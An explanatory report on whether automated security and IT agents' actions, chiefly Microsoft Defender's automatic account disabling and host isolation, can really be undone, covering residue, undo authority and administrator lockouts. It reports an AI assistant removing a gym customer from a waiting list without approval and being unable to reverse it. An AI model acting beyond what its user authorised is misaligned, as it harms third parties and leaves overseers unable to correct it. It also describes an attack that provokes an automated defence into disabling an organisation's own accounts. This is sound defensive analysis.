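# When security and IT actions cannot be undone: reversibility claims for automated agents

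## What it means to undo a security or IT action

Organisations are handing a growing share of their security and IT work to agents, which are software that takes actions without a person carrying out each one. Some agents follow fixed rules, such as locking an account after ten failed sign-ins. Others are trained detectors, which score activity against patterns in past data and act when the score passes a threshold. The newest are language-model agents, which are built on the kind of model that powers a chatbot and connected to an organisation's own tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued jointly with other government agencies in May 2026, describes such agents as able to "independently reason, plan and take actions without requiring human intervention".

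Much of what security agents do is containment, or actions intended to stop an attacker from going further. IT agents mostly change and repair configurations. The set of actions is small, and most have an inverse action, a command meant to undo them.

- Disabling an account switches it off so that nobody can sign in with it, without deleting it; the inverse is enabling it.
- Ending sessions signs a user out of everything currently open; the nearest thing to an inverse is signing in again.
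- Resetting a credential replaces a password or key; in practice the inverse is issuing yet another one, because the old secret is gone or stolen.
- Isolating a host cuts a computer off from the network except for its link to the security service; the inverse is releasing it.
- Quarantining a file moves it to a place where it cannot run; the inverse is restoring it to its folder.
- Blocking an address stops traffic to and from it; the inverse is removing the block or letting it expire.
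- Changing a configuration alters a system's settings or software version; the inverse is rolling back to the earlier version, and a rollback is itself a change, which reapplying the newer version undoes.

### Why the label matters

How much an agent may do alone often depends on which actions are labelled "reversible." *Agentic AI in the SOC*, a practitioner's column published by Security Boulevard in March 2026, advises security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch for attacks, to "[s]tart with actions that are reversible." Its examples include ending a session, quarantining a single machine and briefly blocking a single address. The guardrail in Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* lets language-model incident responders automate "low-risk, reversible steps" and escalates the rest. The rollback plan in the paper's sample isolation order is one line naming the release command.

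Governments use the same idea. In the joint guidance of May 2026, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies ask organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TechInformed reported that they also want a person to approve high-impact or difficult-to-reverse actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. In July, ASD (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses of agents and keep human approval for high-impact actions.

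*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a more detailed version. Some attacks move faster than any approval queue. A computer that is copying company data to an outsider may well have finished before an analyst reads the request to isolate it. Ghanem therefore has an accountable person decide in advance, by setting a pre-authorised action envelope that defines which actions the agent may take at speed and within what bounds. The agent takes these actions immediately and people audit them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it cannot wait, the agent does not take it. An action qualifies for the envelope if the organisation can reverse it on a timescale it can tolerate. Ghanem ranks reversibility above the other criteria because it "converts an error into a cost", and sets a fairly demanding standard for it. Under that standard, an agent may isolate a production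 host on its own only where automatic restoration exists and has been tested.

Much then depends on who decides that an action is reversible, and by what test. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, would let agents act alone on changes they can fully restore, but their five-class rating scheme puts changes to access, credentials or availability among the hard-to-recover ones, where a person approves each action. These include disabling accounts, resetting credentials and isolating hosts, which make up most of containment. The Security Boulevard column describes quarantining one machine as a sensible place to start, while Waghmare and Sufi would require a person's approval every time. Both can point to the same release command, but they differ over what else must be true for the action to count as reversible.

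### Forty minutes on pay day

A hypothetical case shows what a successful inverse action can leave unrepaired. A payroll clerk signs in from a hotel on pay day, and a security agent flags the unfamiliar address as a sign of a stolen password. At 14:30 it disables her account and ends her sessions. The bank accepts payroll files until 15:00. The clerk rings the help desk and waits for an analyst, who concludes at 15:05 that the alert was false. The analyst re-enables the account at 15:10. This works at the first attempt, but the account has been off for forty minutes and the bank's deadline has passed.

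Enabling the account restores her ability to sign in. Her mailbox, her files and her permissions in the payroll system are all still there, since disabling an account deletes nothing. It does not restore:

- the unsaved payroll batch in the session that the agent ended;
- the 15:00 deadline, so that several hundred people receive their wages a day late and some of them miss a rent payment;
- the timesheet transfer that runs under her account every hour, which failed at 15:00 and which somebody now has to start by hand.

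Restoration returns the affected system to its prior state. Residue is whatever harm or change remains after the inverse action has succeeded. Compensation is a further action that reaches an acceptable substitute for the prior state, at a cost. For example, if a delayed payment makes someone miss rent, the company can pay for an express transfer and cover the resulting charges. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally distinguishes restoration from compensation. It calls an action reversible if a second action cancels it exactly, as unsetting a flag cancels setting it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leaves the world in an acceptable state, as when someone who cannot unsend an email sends a correction.

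A user directory records whether an account is enabled or disabled as a flag, which can be switched back. The agent's action on the clerk's account was therefore fully reversible if we consider only the company's user directory, but if we also consider the bank, the action could at best be compensated for, not undone.

### Five questions in one word

"Is it reversible?" runs together at least five questions:

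1. Does an inverse action exist?
2. Does the prior state return?
3. Do the consequences disappear?
4. Who can carry out the undo?
5. How long does it take?

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have studied when an action has an inverse. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) calls an action reversible when other actions can return the system to its original state. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues) gives a more detailed definition, in which a state is the full set of facts true at a given moment. An action is undoable in a given state if, after it is taken, some sequence of available actions leads back to that state. It is undoable without qualification if this holds for every reachable state in which the agent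 could take it. The sequence may be long, and none of its steps has to look like the opposite of the original action. The paper also proves that a system can always get back to its starting state if and only if every one of its actions is undoable. A single step that cannot be undone can therefore leave an agent unable to return to its starting state, even after many harmless steps.

Meeting the definition takes more than a table that pairs each command with its opposite. Suppose an agent disables a batch of accounts without checking which are enabled, and one belongs to a former employee whose account an administrator had already disabled. Afterwards all the accounts look the same, and an undo that enables every account the agent touched gives the former employee a working account. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the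 general rule, taken from earlier work, that when an action overwrites something its preconditions do not fix, different starting states can lead to the same end state, and no single reverse procedure can guarantee a return to each of them. Undoing such an action reliably therefore requires a record of the starting state.

Even with a record, the prior state may come back only in part. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, built a prototype "undo button" for Amazon's cloud services and found that some operations that seem reversible are not. For example, starting a stopped virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) does not fully reverse the stop, because the machine may not get back its old identifier or its dynamically assigned network address. Routine jobs like adding a replica to a database or resizing a machine can cause these losses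 because they can require a restart.

Weber and colleagues' tool checks operations against a list of the properties that must be restored, rather than requiring that everything be restored. An operator who resizes a layer of web servers can safely leave creation timestamps off the list, but one whose firewall admits a machine by its address needs to include the address. Daum and colleagues relax the requirement differently. They accept any state at least as good as the old one, meaning that every fact that was true before is true again, even if other facts have also become true. Both approaches are reasonable engineering, but they make "the prior state returned" a claim relative to somebody's list, and a short list makes the claim easy to satisfy.

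Consequences are harder, because they lie outside the system that the agent changed. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a full record of the prior state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the action;
- the party whose authority the agent uses can already write that state back, without another person stepping in;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

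The clerk's case fails the last condition. The bank closed its payroll run without her file, and no entry in the company's directory can reopen it. Taken literally, the condition also rules out exact restoration for almost any containment that works against a live attacker, because an intruder whose session suddenly ends is an outsider who has seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi soften the condition somewhat. They rate a change with only incidental notifications by whether the change itself is recoverable, and they concede that another reviewer might draw this boundary elsewhere. But they maintain that the existence of an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy", and the payroll case seems to support them.

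Their condition about writing the state back concerns undo authority, the access and permissions needed to carry out the inverse action. Permission to take an action does not guarantee undo authority. In August 2026 ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had reserved classes in an Australian gym's booking system. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved, and could not reverse the removal. In a company network, an agent that disables accounts can create the same problem if it disables those of the only people able to re-enable them. Microsoft's Defender security product, for instance, has an undo function for its automatic account disabling, but an administrator must still be able to sign in to use it. Many organisations keep an emergency account, also called a break-glass account, for this situation.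 It is an administrator account kept apart from normal controls for use when all others have lost access.

Time to restore runs from the decision to undo an action until the affected people and services work normally again. For the clerk's company, it began at 15:05 and ended when the wages arrived the next day, although the inverse action took only five minutes. It excludes the thirty-five minutes before anyone decided to undo anything, even though that delay caused most of the damage. Machines also add delays. Weber and colleagues' prototype took about 145 seconds to carry out a ten-step recovery plan, which is quick for a web server but slow for a payment system.

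Canonaco and colleagues include delay and expense in their definition of reversibility. Because an action that is reversible in principle may still need a long, costly or disruptive recovery, they ask whether it can be reversed within a budget *k*. In their example, every step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" costs at most 1. Undoing a shipped order to get back to the full cart means returning the item, searching again and adding it again, which costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 if all goes well. But the item can become unavailable before the agent adds it, and then the search starts over. Planners commonly assume that an action repeated forever will produce each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. Under that assumption, the agent is certain to succeed eventually, but the cost has no upper limit.

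Canonaco and colleagues searched for ways to reverse 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks. The search certified a finite worst-case budget for 383 of them. For another 506, it constructed a recovery that was guaranteed but of unbounded cost, as can happen when restarting a server that sometimes fails to start. Of those 506, 504 come from a single benchmark domain, so the proportion is no guide to IT systems. The category still matters, because an operator who is correctly told that such an action is reversible doesn't know when the service will be back. Where an action has no acceptable finite bound, Canonaco and colleagues would have the agent ask a human before acting.

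### Where residue comes from

The missed deadline at the clerk's company is a downstream effect, meaning harm to people and services that depended on whatever the agent switched off. The Security Boulevard column gives a more serious hypothetical example, in which an agent disables an account that appears to belong to a compromised administrator. It is actually a service account, which software uses to sign in, and it supports an integration that the company's revenue depends on.

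Residue has three other sources that matter for security and IT agents. The first is the tip-off, an action that shows attackers they have been discovered. Re-enabling a disabled account does not erase that knowledge, and the attackers may already have moved to another way in. The second is lost evidence, especially volatile evidence such as memory contents and live connections, which disappears when a machine is restarted or rebuilt and also fades if the machine is left running. The third is the cascading outage, in which one system's failure causes others to fail. Reversing the original change repairs the first system, but the others may need to be recovered one by one.

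## Microsoft Defender's automatic account disabling and the test that locked out a domain

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products that watch an organisation's computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. In November 2022 Microsoft added automatic attack disruption, a security agent that contains attacks in progress. It can disable accounts without asking anyone. Microsoft assures customers that "all automatic actions can be undone by your security team". A laboratory test and accounts from administrators who were locked out now provide some evidence of how well this claim of reversibility holds up.

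Microsoft Defender disabled more than 120,000 accounts over six months, or about 20,000 a month, according to Schneiter and Rüefli's 2025 conference slides, *Make Microsoft Defender XDR Work for You*. The slides also report 35,000 disrupted attacks a month, a figure that Cyber Security News attributes to Microsoft's researchers.

### From scattered alerts to a disabled account

Many organisations keep two directories of users. Active Directory runs on the organisation's own servers, called domain controllers, which check passwords and control access to the computers and files in its network, or domain. Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, controls access to cloud email and documents and to the Defender portal, the website where analysts see incidents and respond to them. Each organisation's own area of Microsoft's cloud is called its tenant. Hybrid organisations sync accounts from Active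 Directory to Entra ID, so people can use one password for both.

Schneiter and Rüefli give the example of an attack on a financial services company in January 2025. A user clicked the link in a phishing email. Defender's products raised separate alerts about the click, a sign-in from an anonymous address and a sign-in with unfamiliar properties. Each of these can be innocent, since people often click bad links without coming to harm, and they sometimes sign in from hotels. Defender correlates such alerts into a single incident, and together they suggested that somebody had stolen the user's sign-in. The agent then identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls and acts on them. In this case, it disabled the user's account on the company's servers and in the cloud 20 minutes after the attack began.

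Microsoft says the models behind these decisions include graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models. This report treats the agent as a trained detector with a fixed set of actions. It does not make its own plan, as a language-model agent would.

How Defender disables an account depends on which directory holds it. For accounts in Active Directory, Defender for Identity, the product that monitors directories, uses a small program called a sensor on the domain controller. Microsoft explains that, by default, the sensor disables the account while acting as LocalSystem, the domain controller's built-in system account. For an account that exists only in Entra ID, an application that Microsoft manages inside the customer's tenant makes the change. If an account syncs from one directory to the other, attack disruption disables it in both, though the cloud account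 may be disabled later. *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) presents a case from March 2024 in which the cloud account was disabled only after the change had synced from the local directory.

ThreatDefence's *Solving AD-Synced Identity Containment Challenge* advises disabling a hybrid user in Active Directory as well as ending the cloud sessions, because otherwise the sync can re-enable the cloud account. Microsoft warns that customers' own scripts can cause a similar problem. A job that regularly checks that every current employee has an enabled account may accidentally re-enable one that attack disruption has just disabled, while the attacker is still active.

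The agent also has a milder option, which Microsoft calls "contain user". This leaves the account enabled in the directory, but each computer that runs Defender for Endpoint, the product that protects individual machines, blocks the account from making the kinds of connection that attackers use to move around a network. Appel's *Automatic attack disruption in Microsoft 365 XDR* lists network logons, file sharing and remote desktop among them, and adds that containment can end remote desktop sessions already in progress. A computer without Defender for Endpoint will still accept the account.

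These actions also differ in how long they last. Microsoft describes user containment as temporary and says that device isolation, the newest of the automatic actions, has a "built-in auto-release mechanism to prevent prolonged business impact". But account disablement, the most likely of the three to lock out an administrator, prevents sign-in until an administrator re-enables the account.

Re-enabling a disabled account is simple. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an analyst opens the incident in the Defender portal, clicks the user in a diagram of the attack and selects "enable user". The same command is available from the Action center, a log of everything Defender has done.

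### What 99% confidence covers

Microsoft's answer to worries about wrongful disabling is that the agent acts only when it is very sure. Microsoft says that it keeps confidence at 99% or higher for containment actions, and defines confidence as detector precision. In the usual definition, precision is the share of a detector's hits that turn out to be real:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

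Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) gives a higher figure, "more than 99.99%", for ransomware, meaning attacks that encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. If these figures applied to 20,000 disablements a month, 99% precision would allow up to 200 wrongful ones and 99.99% would allow up to two. This is only a rough guide, because Microsoft evaluates detector hits, and one hit may lead to several disabled accounts or to none.

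To achieve these figures, Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode and then releases them in stages, and experts review what the agent has done. The little informal evidence available is consistent with these figures, though it is one person's experience and cannot establish a rate. In the forum thread *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, mtcsb (2024) asked how to run the product in a mode that only detects. Another user replied that, in their experience, disruption had seldom triggered, had been fully justified each time, and had an undo button anyway.

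I would not lean on precision too heavily, even if the 99% is exactly right, because of what it measures.

Precision counts disabling an account as correct if the attack was real. It doesn't measure what the account was needed for, how many other accounts were disabled in the same hour, or whether anyone was left who could re-enable them. If an attacker has stolen the only administrator's password, disabling that account counts as a true positive even though it leaves no administrator to re-enable it.

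### Eighteen accounts out of eighteen

Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tested what happens when correct-looking detections accumulate. Enriquez (2026) uses the paper's title, *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, as the name for a technique in which an attacker provokes an automated defence into disabling the organisation's own access. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the defence, because the defence works as designed on evidence the attacker has arranged for it to find.

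Enriquez built a hybrid test environment with 18 user identities and simulated a human intruder working through several of them, as CSO Online reported in *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Once the activity met Defender's confidence thresholds, automated actions disabled all 18 Active Directory identities. They included the local domain administrator, the account with full control over the domain, and the result in Enriquez's words was "rendering the domain inaccessible". (CSO Online's article opens by linking the finding to the new device isolation feature, but what locked people out was the disabling of accounts.)

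The test involved only eighteen accounts, as many as a very small company might have, and a laboratory has no analysts on shift who might notice the third or fourth disablement and step in. An attacker would have to appear active in far more places to disable every account at a firm of ten thousand, but doesn't need to disable them all. A large company may have only a handful of administrator accounts, and Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can use unconfigured features of this kind to disrupt those accounts and delay the response.

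Disabling each of the 18 accounts was defensible on its own, because an intruder who can operate through an account has compromised it, and a compromised account ought to be off. Enriquez objects to the combined effect, arguing that systems of this kind act when a threshold is met and do not consistently consider the organisation as a whole. Eighteen defensible decisions can add up to an outage that no sensible person would have ordered. The test is therefore better evidence that the agent lacked a limit on its total actions than that its detection was poor. It shows that the outcome is possible under laboratory conditions, but not how often attackers could cause it in practice.

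### A response that looked like an attack

Enriquez also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which the agent was right but still caused trouble. A user fell for a phishing message and entered a password on a malicious website. Defender detected this and, within minutes, disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins across multiple managed devices.

The organisation's analysts did not realise that Defender was doing this. They saw restrictions appearing on one machine after another and mistook them for lateral movement, an intruder's spread from computer to computer. They began an emergency escalation that involved the security leadership, and found only after further investigation that the restrictions were Defender's containment measures.

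The way user containment works helps explain the mistake. Each protected device enforces the containment separately, so a single decision about one person can look in the logs like many events in many places. Microsoft does label the agent's work with an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner on the incident page. The incident's title can also include the words "attack disruption", the Action center lists each action, and customers can subscribe to email notifications. Evidently the analysts either did not see any of this in time or did not take it in.

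This is a single incident reported by one researcher, but it involved a loss that the payroll clerk's case did not. Re-enabling the account does not give back the hours that senior staff spent on a false emergency. Reversal can also be delayed, because an analyst who believes that an attacker caused the restrictions has no reason to look for Undo and may well restrict more accounts.

### Who can still reach Undo

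The sensor disables and re-enables Active Directory accounts as LocalSystem, so it can still re-enable them when every administrator in the domain has lost access. But a person has to start the process, which requires signing in to the Defender portal through Entra ID with a suitable role.

The important question about an administrator's account is therefore whether it exists in one directory or both. Microsoft's documentation implies roughly the following.

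| Accounts that are off | Who can still start the undo |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Any administrator with a suitable role |
| Administrators with accounts only in Active Directory | A cloud administrator, through the Defender portal, provided the sensor still works |
| Administrators with accounts that sync to the cloud | An administrator with a cloud-only account, or the holder of an emergency account |
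| Every administrator with a suitable role, emergency accounts included | Nobody inside the organisation; it must ask Microsoft |

In Enriquez's test, a cloud-only administrator with the right role could in principle have recovered the domain through the portal. Administrators who use one synced account for everything would have been locked out of the portal too.

Re-enabling a disabled account requires the right role as well as a working account. For Entra ID, Microsoft lists five roles that can do it, including User Administrator and Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. The list does not include Helpdesk Administrators, who can end a user's sessions, or Security Administrators and Security Operators, who can mark an account as compromised. The analyst on shift may therefore be able to contain a user but not reverse the containment. Microsoft also notes that some roles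 are limited in what they can do to holders of other roles, which matters most when the disabled account belongs to an administrator.

CIAOPS's 2024 blog post *My kingdom for a global admin login* illustrates the table's last row. Defender flagged the Global Administrator account that the author regularly used as compromised and disabled it. He could still log in with the emergency account, but he had earlier restricted its permissions so much for security that it could not re-enable anything. The post is a single report about a non-production tenant, and its author never established why Defender disabled the account.

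Most of the remaining work was proving who he was. Normally only an administrator can open a support request, so he opened one from a different tenant, which Microsoft had to cancel and replace with one for the correct tenant. Microsoft's data protection team then asked him to prove ownership by adding a DNS record to each of three domains, but for two of them, DNS was managed inside the tenant he was locked out of. He found an application credential that still let him look up the tenant's users and domains, but it too lacked the rights to enable the account. He finally showed his face and photo identification on a video call, and a second party at Microsoft had to sign off.

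Microsoft did not re-enable the disabled account even then. It reset the password of another Global Administrator account, whose details the author had forgotten, and he signed in with that. The process took about two weeks. Enabling a user takes one click in the portal, and the delay came entirely from finding someone with the authority to do it. He first advises testing regularly that the emergency account can enable accounts and reset passwords as well as sign in.

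In another single report, *All Global Administrator accounts locked by Microsoft Identity Protection*, nouri (2025) wrote on Microsoft's help forum in December 2025 that every Global Administrator in a school or university's tenant was locked out at the same time. The user attributed this to Identity Protection, a different Microsoft feature from attack disruption, and suspected that it was triggered by repeated outside attempts to sign in under known administrators' names. Waiting and using trusted devices did not help, and a second administrator's account was locked too. The accepted answer, which an AI system generated, was to contact Microsoft support and to set up emergency accounts in future. The thread does not record how the case ended, so it is weak evidence about recovery, but it suggests that automated controls other than attack disruption can also leave a tenant without an administrator.

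The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Disable On-Premise Active Directory (AD) Accounts with Privileged Roles in Entra ID* (2025), a playbook for people who disable administrators' accounts by hand during an incident. CISA tells them to identify any emergency accounts beforehand, and to consider using those accounts to restore access if all administrators are locked out. A person following the playbook makes this check before disabling the first account, but nobody is there to make it when an automatic agent acts, so the organisation has to have identified its emergency accounts in advance.

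### What enabling an account leaves undone

If someone does manage to use Undo quickly, the user's data is intact, as the payroll clerk's was, but several other things may not be restored.

Schneiter and Rüefli include ending a user's sessions among the agent's possible responses, alongside disabling the account. Microsoft's list of supported actions includes "Enable" to reverse "Disable", but nothing to reverse "Revoke session" or "Force password change".

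Scheduled jobs are a bigger problem because nobody is watching them run. If a job such as the clerk's hourly timesheet transfer fails while the account is disabled, that run stays missed unless the scheduling software retries it or someone notices. A missed nightly backup may go unnoticed until someone needs that night's copy.

Disabling an account can also trigger changes in linked applications. Many companies connect outside services to their directory so that employees who leave lose access everywhere at once. These services may treat a disabled account as a departure and remove the person from projects or reassign their work. When the account is re-enabled, the person may be able to sign in again without those changes being reversed. Attack disruption can now also act directly on accounts outside the company's own directories. Microsoft says that Defender can disable compromised accounts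 on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, and there is preview support for Amazon's cloud and for Okta, an outside identity provider. Re-enabling someone's Active Directory account would not by itself reverse a separate action on GitHub.

Some organisations run scripts that reclaim software licences from disabled accounts to save money, so a user whose account is disabled by attack disruption can lose their licence even though attack disruption does not remove it. Cloud services commonly keep an unlicensed user's data for a limited period and then delete it. The period depends on the service and the organisation's retention settings, and re-enabling the account does not prevent the deletion unless the licence is also restored. This hardly matters for an account that is disabled for an hour, but it matters more for one that stays disabled through a two-week dispute about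 identity, or one that an analyst correctly disabled and everybody then forgot.

The last two kinds of residue arise only where other software reacts to the account's status. Microsoft warns about scripts that re-enable employees' accounts, which is good evidence that such software exists and can interfere with the agent. An organisation could find most of this software in advance by listing the programs that read the enabled flag and what each one does when the flag changes.

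### Exclusions, tuning and switching off

Microsoft declined to comment to CSO Online on Enriquez's paper but repeated its general guidance to leave attack disruption on. A spokesperson said that opting out "materially increases risk" because in attacks such as human-operated ransomware and business email takeovers, attackers can do significant damage in even a few extra minutes. Microsoft advises customers who want more control to tune the automation for particular device groups and exclude selected users, devices or addresses. The spokesperson added that customers can reverse automated responses "at any time", but the CIAOPS case shows that this is true only for those who can still sign in with the right role.

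According to Microsoft's set-up instructions, attack disruption can act without manual approval on groups of devices set to the "semi" automation level. An administrator could reasonably assume otherwise, because Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes several "semi" levels, the strictest of which requires approval for all remediation actions. To keep the agent from containing a group of devices, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which also stops automated investigation of ordinary threats on those devices.

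The main control for accounts is the exclusion list, and Microsoft's advice on using it is mixed. *Exclude assets* cautions against using it at all, since each exclusion weakens the protection, while Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* suggests that customers might use it for sensitive accounts. CIAOPS's *Excluding a user from Attack Disruption* (2024), published after the lockout described in the CIAOPS post, gives instructions with a similar caution. Setting up an exclusion requires a Security Administrator or higher, so it has to be done before anyone is locked out. For Active Directory accounts, an exclusion does not cover responses that the organisation's own custom detection rules trigger.

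Excluding every administrator in response to Enriquez's test would stop Defender from automatically disabling the accounts that attackers most want. In every successful human-operated ransomware deployment that Microsoft had observed, the attackers had obtained either an account with domain administrator powers or local administrator passwords. Schneiter and Rüefli mention a customer with ten compromised domain administrator accounts, where the attackers targeted 2,000 devices and Defender saved 97% of them.

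An attack on a small manufacturer shows the danger of leaving even one such account active. According to Microsoft, the attackers took over a domain administrator account and used it to create two more. When they tried to run ransomware, Defender contained the original account and one of the new ones. The attackers then signed in with the other, still unused, account and began encrypting machines over the network. Defender contained that account too, along with the domain controller they were working from, and blocked the encryption on the devices it protected. A rule that always left one administrator account active would have left the attackers with the access they needed, unless it could distinguish a legitimate administrator's account from one the attackers had just created.

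Enriquez asks for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges and limits that apply to the system as a whole. Microsoft already does something similar for devices. *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* (Fenigshtein, 2025) describes a framework that classifies devices by role and importance and adapts the response to each. Under this framework, Defender can contain a compromised domain controller selectively, blocking the attacker's activity while the server keeps checking other users' passwords. Under a comparable rule for user accounts, Defender might contain an administrator's account before disabling it, or call in a human when disabling an account would leave no one able to undo the action.

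Until something like that exists, a narrow exclusion looks like the best compromise. An organisation can keep one or two cloud-only emergency accounts, give them the rights to re-enable others, and exclude them from attack disruption, while leaving every working administrator covered. An attacker who obtained an excluded account would face no automatic response. But staff hardly ever use emergency accounts, so any sign-in to one is unusual enough to justify calling a person immediately.

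A customer who still wants the feature off must open a support case and explain why. The automatic actions then stop, but alerts about attacks continue. Whether this is safer depends largely on who reads the alerts overnight. Ullrich considers the feature most important for organisations with under-resourced security teams, but these organisations are also the least likely to have tested an emergency account.

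## Automatic host isolation and the evidence it keeps or loses

Malicious software already running on a computer may continue after Defender disables the user's account. In May 2026 Microsoft therefore added a preview feature that lets attack disruption also isolate the compromised computer. An analyst can release the computer with a click, and trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) calls the automation reversible. That claim is harder to defend for computers than for accounts, because an isolated computer keeps running, whereas the directory flag that disables an account stays the same until someone changes it back. The computer may hold unfinished work, other people may need it, and its memory may contain the only record of what the attacker did.

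### QNET's 128 seconds

QNET is a direct-selling company with staff in many countries and a small security team. Microsoft reports that a user there opened a malicious file, probably from an email or a browser download. The file ran mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse, and mshta.exe fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled.

At 09:23:20 two Defender detectors raised alerts within the same second. The agent spent the next 102 seconds correlating them, found no sign that the attacker had reached other machines, and chose to isolate the computer. Isolation began at 09:25:16 and finished 12 seconds later, 128 seconds after the first alerts. Microsoft saw no malicious activity after that, and the computer was already isolated when an analyst picked up the incident.

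This is the vendor's own account, written to announce the feature, and the only other voice in it is a satisfied customer's chief information officer. The clock also starts late. Microsoft's timeline puts the opening of the file somewhere between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker's code may have been on the machine for up to 55 minutes before isolation. (Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft dates the opening to about 09:23:20, and the two versions are hard to reconcile.)

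The incident is decent evidence that the agent can isolate a computer quickly once its detectors fire. It is weaker evidence that isolation prevented a serious breach, because nobody knows what the attacker would have done next. It provides no evidence about reversal, because Microsoft does not report when anyone released the computer, what the user lost in the meantime or whether an analyst copied the computer's memory.

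### What isolation cuts and what release reconnects

Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* describes two modes. Full isolation blocks every connection except the one to Defender, while selective isolation also allows programs, services or addresses that an administrator has listed in advance. According to trackr.live, automatic isolation defaults to the selective mode if an organisation has defined such exceptions.

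Old exceptions therefore need checking. If a rule names a program but no address, that program can reach any address while the machine is isolated. An administrator may have written the rule for occasional use by an analyst who was watching the machine, but the agent will now apply it even when nobody is watching. If the rule is corrected while a machine is isolated, the correction takes effect only after someone releases the machine and isolates it again.

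Only workstations that run Defender for Endpoint and that the organisation manages through it are eligible for automatic isolation. For other machines, the agent can still use an older action, device containment, in which the protected computers around a suspect machine block communication with it. This needs no software on the suspect machine, but it does little about a compromised laptop on a café's network, where there are no protected computers to block it.

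A laptop is often off when the agent decides to isolate it. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, after which an administrator must reissue the order. If someone closes an infected laptop on Thursday evening and opens it on Tuesday, it may therefore rejoin the network without being isolated. If they open it on Saturday instead, they may lose the connection because of something that happened two days earlier.

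Attic Security notes that isolation ordered manually by an analyst lasts until somebody lifts it. Automatic isolation ends by itself after a defined window, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft calls it time-limited in its announcement but does not specify the duration. It does give a limit for user containment, a milder measure that lapses within five days. Automatic expiry restores access for a user whose machine has been forgotten, but this reversal can also do harm by returning an uninvestigated machine to the network with the attacker's software still on it.

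Release restores the network connection, usually within minutes. To release a machine, the analyst needs permission to take remediation actions, and the machine must be able to reach Microsoft's cloud. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* explains that the agent on the machine always initiates contact, so a release order waits until the agent next checks in. If an organisation routes all of a laptop's traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company network, isolation can block the tunnel and prevent the laptop from reaching the service that would release it. Microsoft warns of similar problems on networks that use web proxies.

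Microsoft supplies a script that forces an unresponsive Windows machine out of isolation. The script works on one named machine and expires after three days. Because the machine is offline, someone will probably have to bring the script to it. If the employee works from home, a release that normally takes one click could require a courier.

Even a prompt release leaves several kinds of residue:

- Interrupted transfers and transactions do not resume by themselves unless the software was built to resume them. An order may have reached the warehouse system but not the accounts system, and someone then has to find the mismatch and correct it.
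- Work can disappear from the machine itself. A long web form may expire before the user can submit it, and a document that normally saves to the cloud may return as two conflicting versions.
- Services that depended on the machine may have failed while it was away. Workstations are not supposed to provide services, but many offices have a desktop under somebody's desk that sends out the nightly report.

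Users may not know that their machine has been isolated. Windows displays a message, but macOS and Linux do not, so trackr.live recommends preparing the help desk for people who report that the network is broken.

### Why a server is different

When an agent isolates a workstation, it mainly disrupts one person's work, but hundreds of people and programs may depend on a server. Releasing the server does not put them back where they were. For example, if a standby database took over during the isolation, someone has to reconcile the two copies before the original can return to service.

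Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, also blocks traffic to every virtual machine on it. Isolating one host could therefore cut off the payroll system, the file store and the company website together.

Microsoft keeps servers out of automatic isolation. Defender uses selective containment for domain controllers and for servers that assign network addresses or look up names, blocking particular ports and directions of traffic. This is a sensible compromise, but the attacker may still have some ability to move through the network, and it depends on the system correctly identifying the server's role.

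Whether a machine is a workstation or a server is only a rough guide to whether an organisation can do without it. trackr.live lists a trading-floor workstation and a tablet in a surgical suite among the machines that might need an exemption. Both are end-user devices, but a few minutes offline could do more harm than an hour's outage on a minor server. It recommends that the business draw up the list of exemptions, because security analysts cannot be expected to know what every machine is for.

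### Which traces vanish first

To find out what an attacker did, investigators use traces that last for very different lengths of time. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise collecting the shortest-lived first, an approach known as the order of volatility. Slightly simplified, their order is:

1. The processor's registers and cache, which change constantly.
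2. Memory, the list of running programs and the state of the network, including recent contacts with neighbouring machines.
3. Temporary file systems, which many computers clear when they restart.
4. The disk.
5. Logs that other machines hold about this one.
6. The physical set-up of the network, and finally archived backups.

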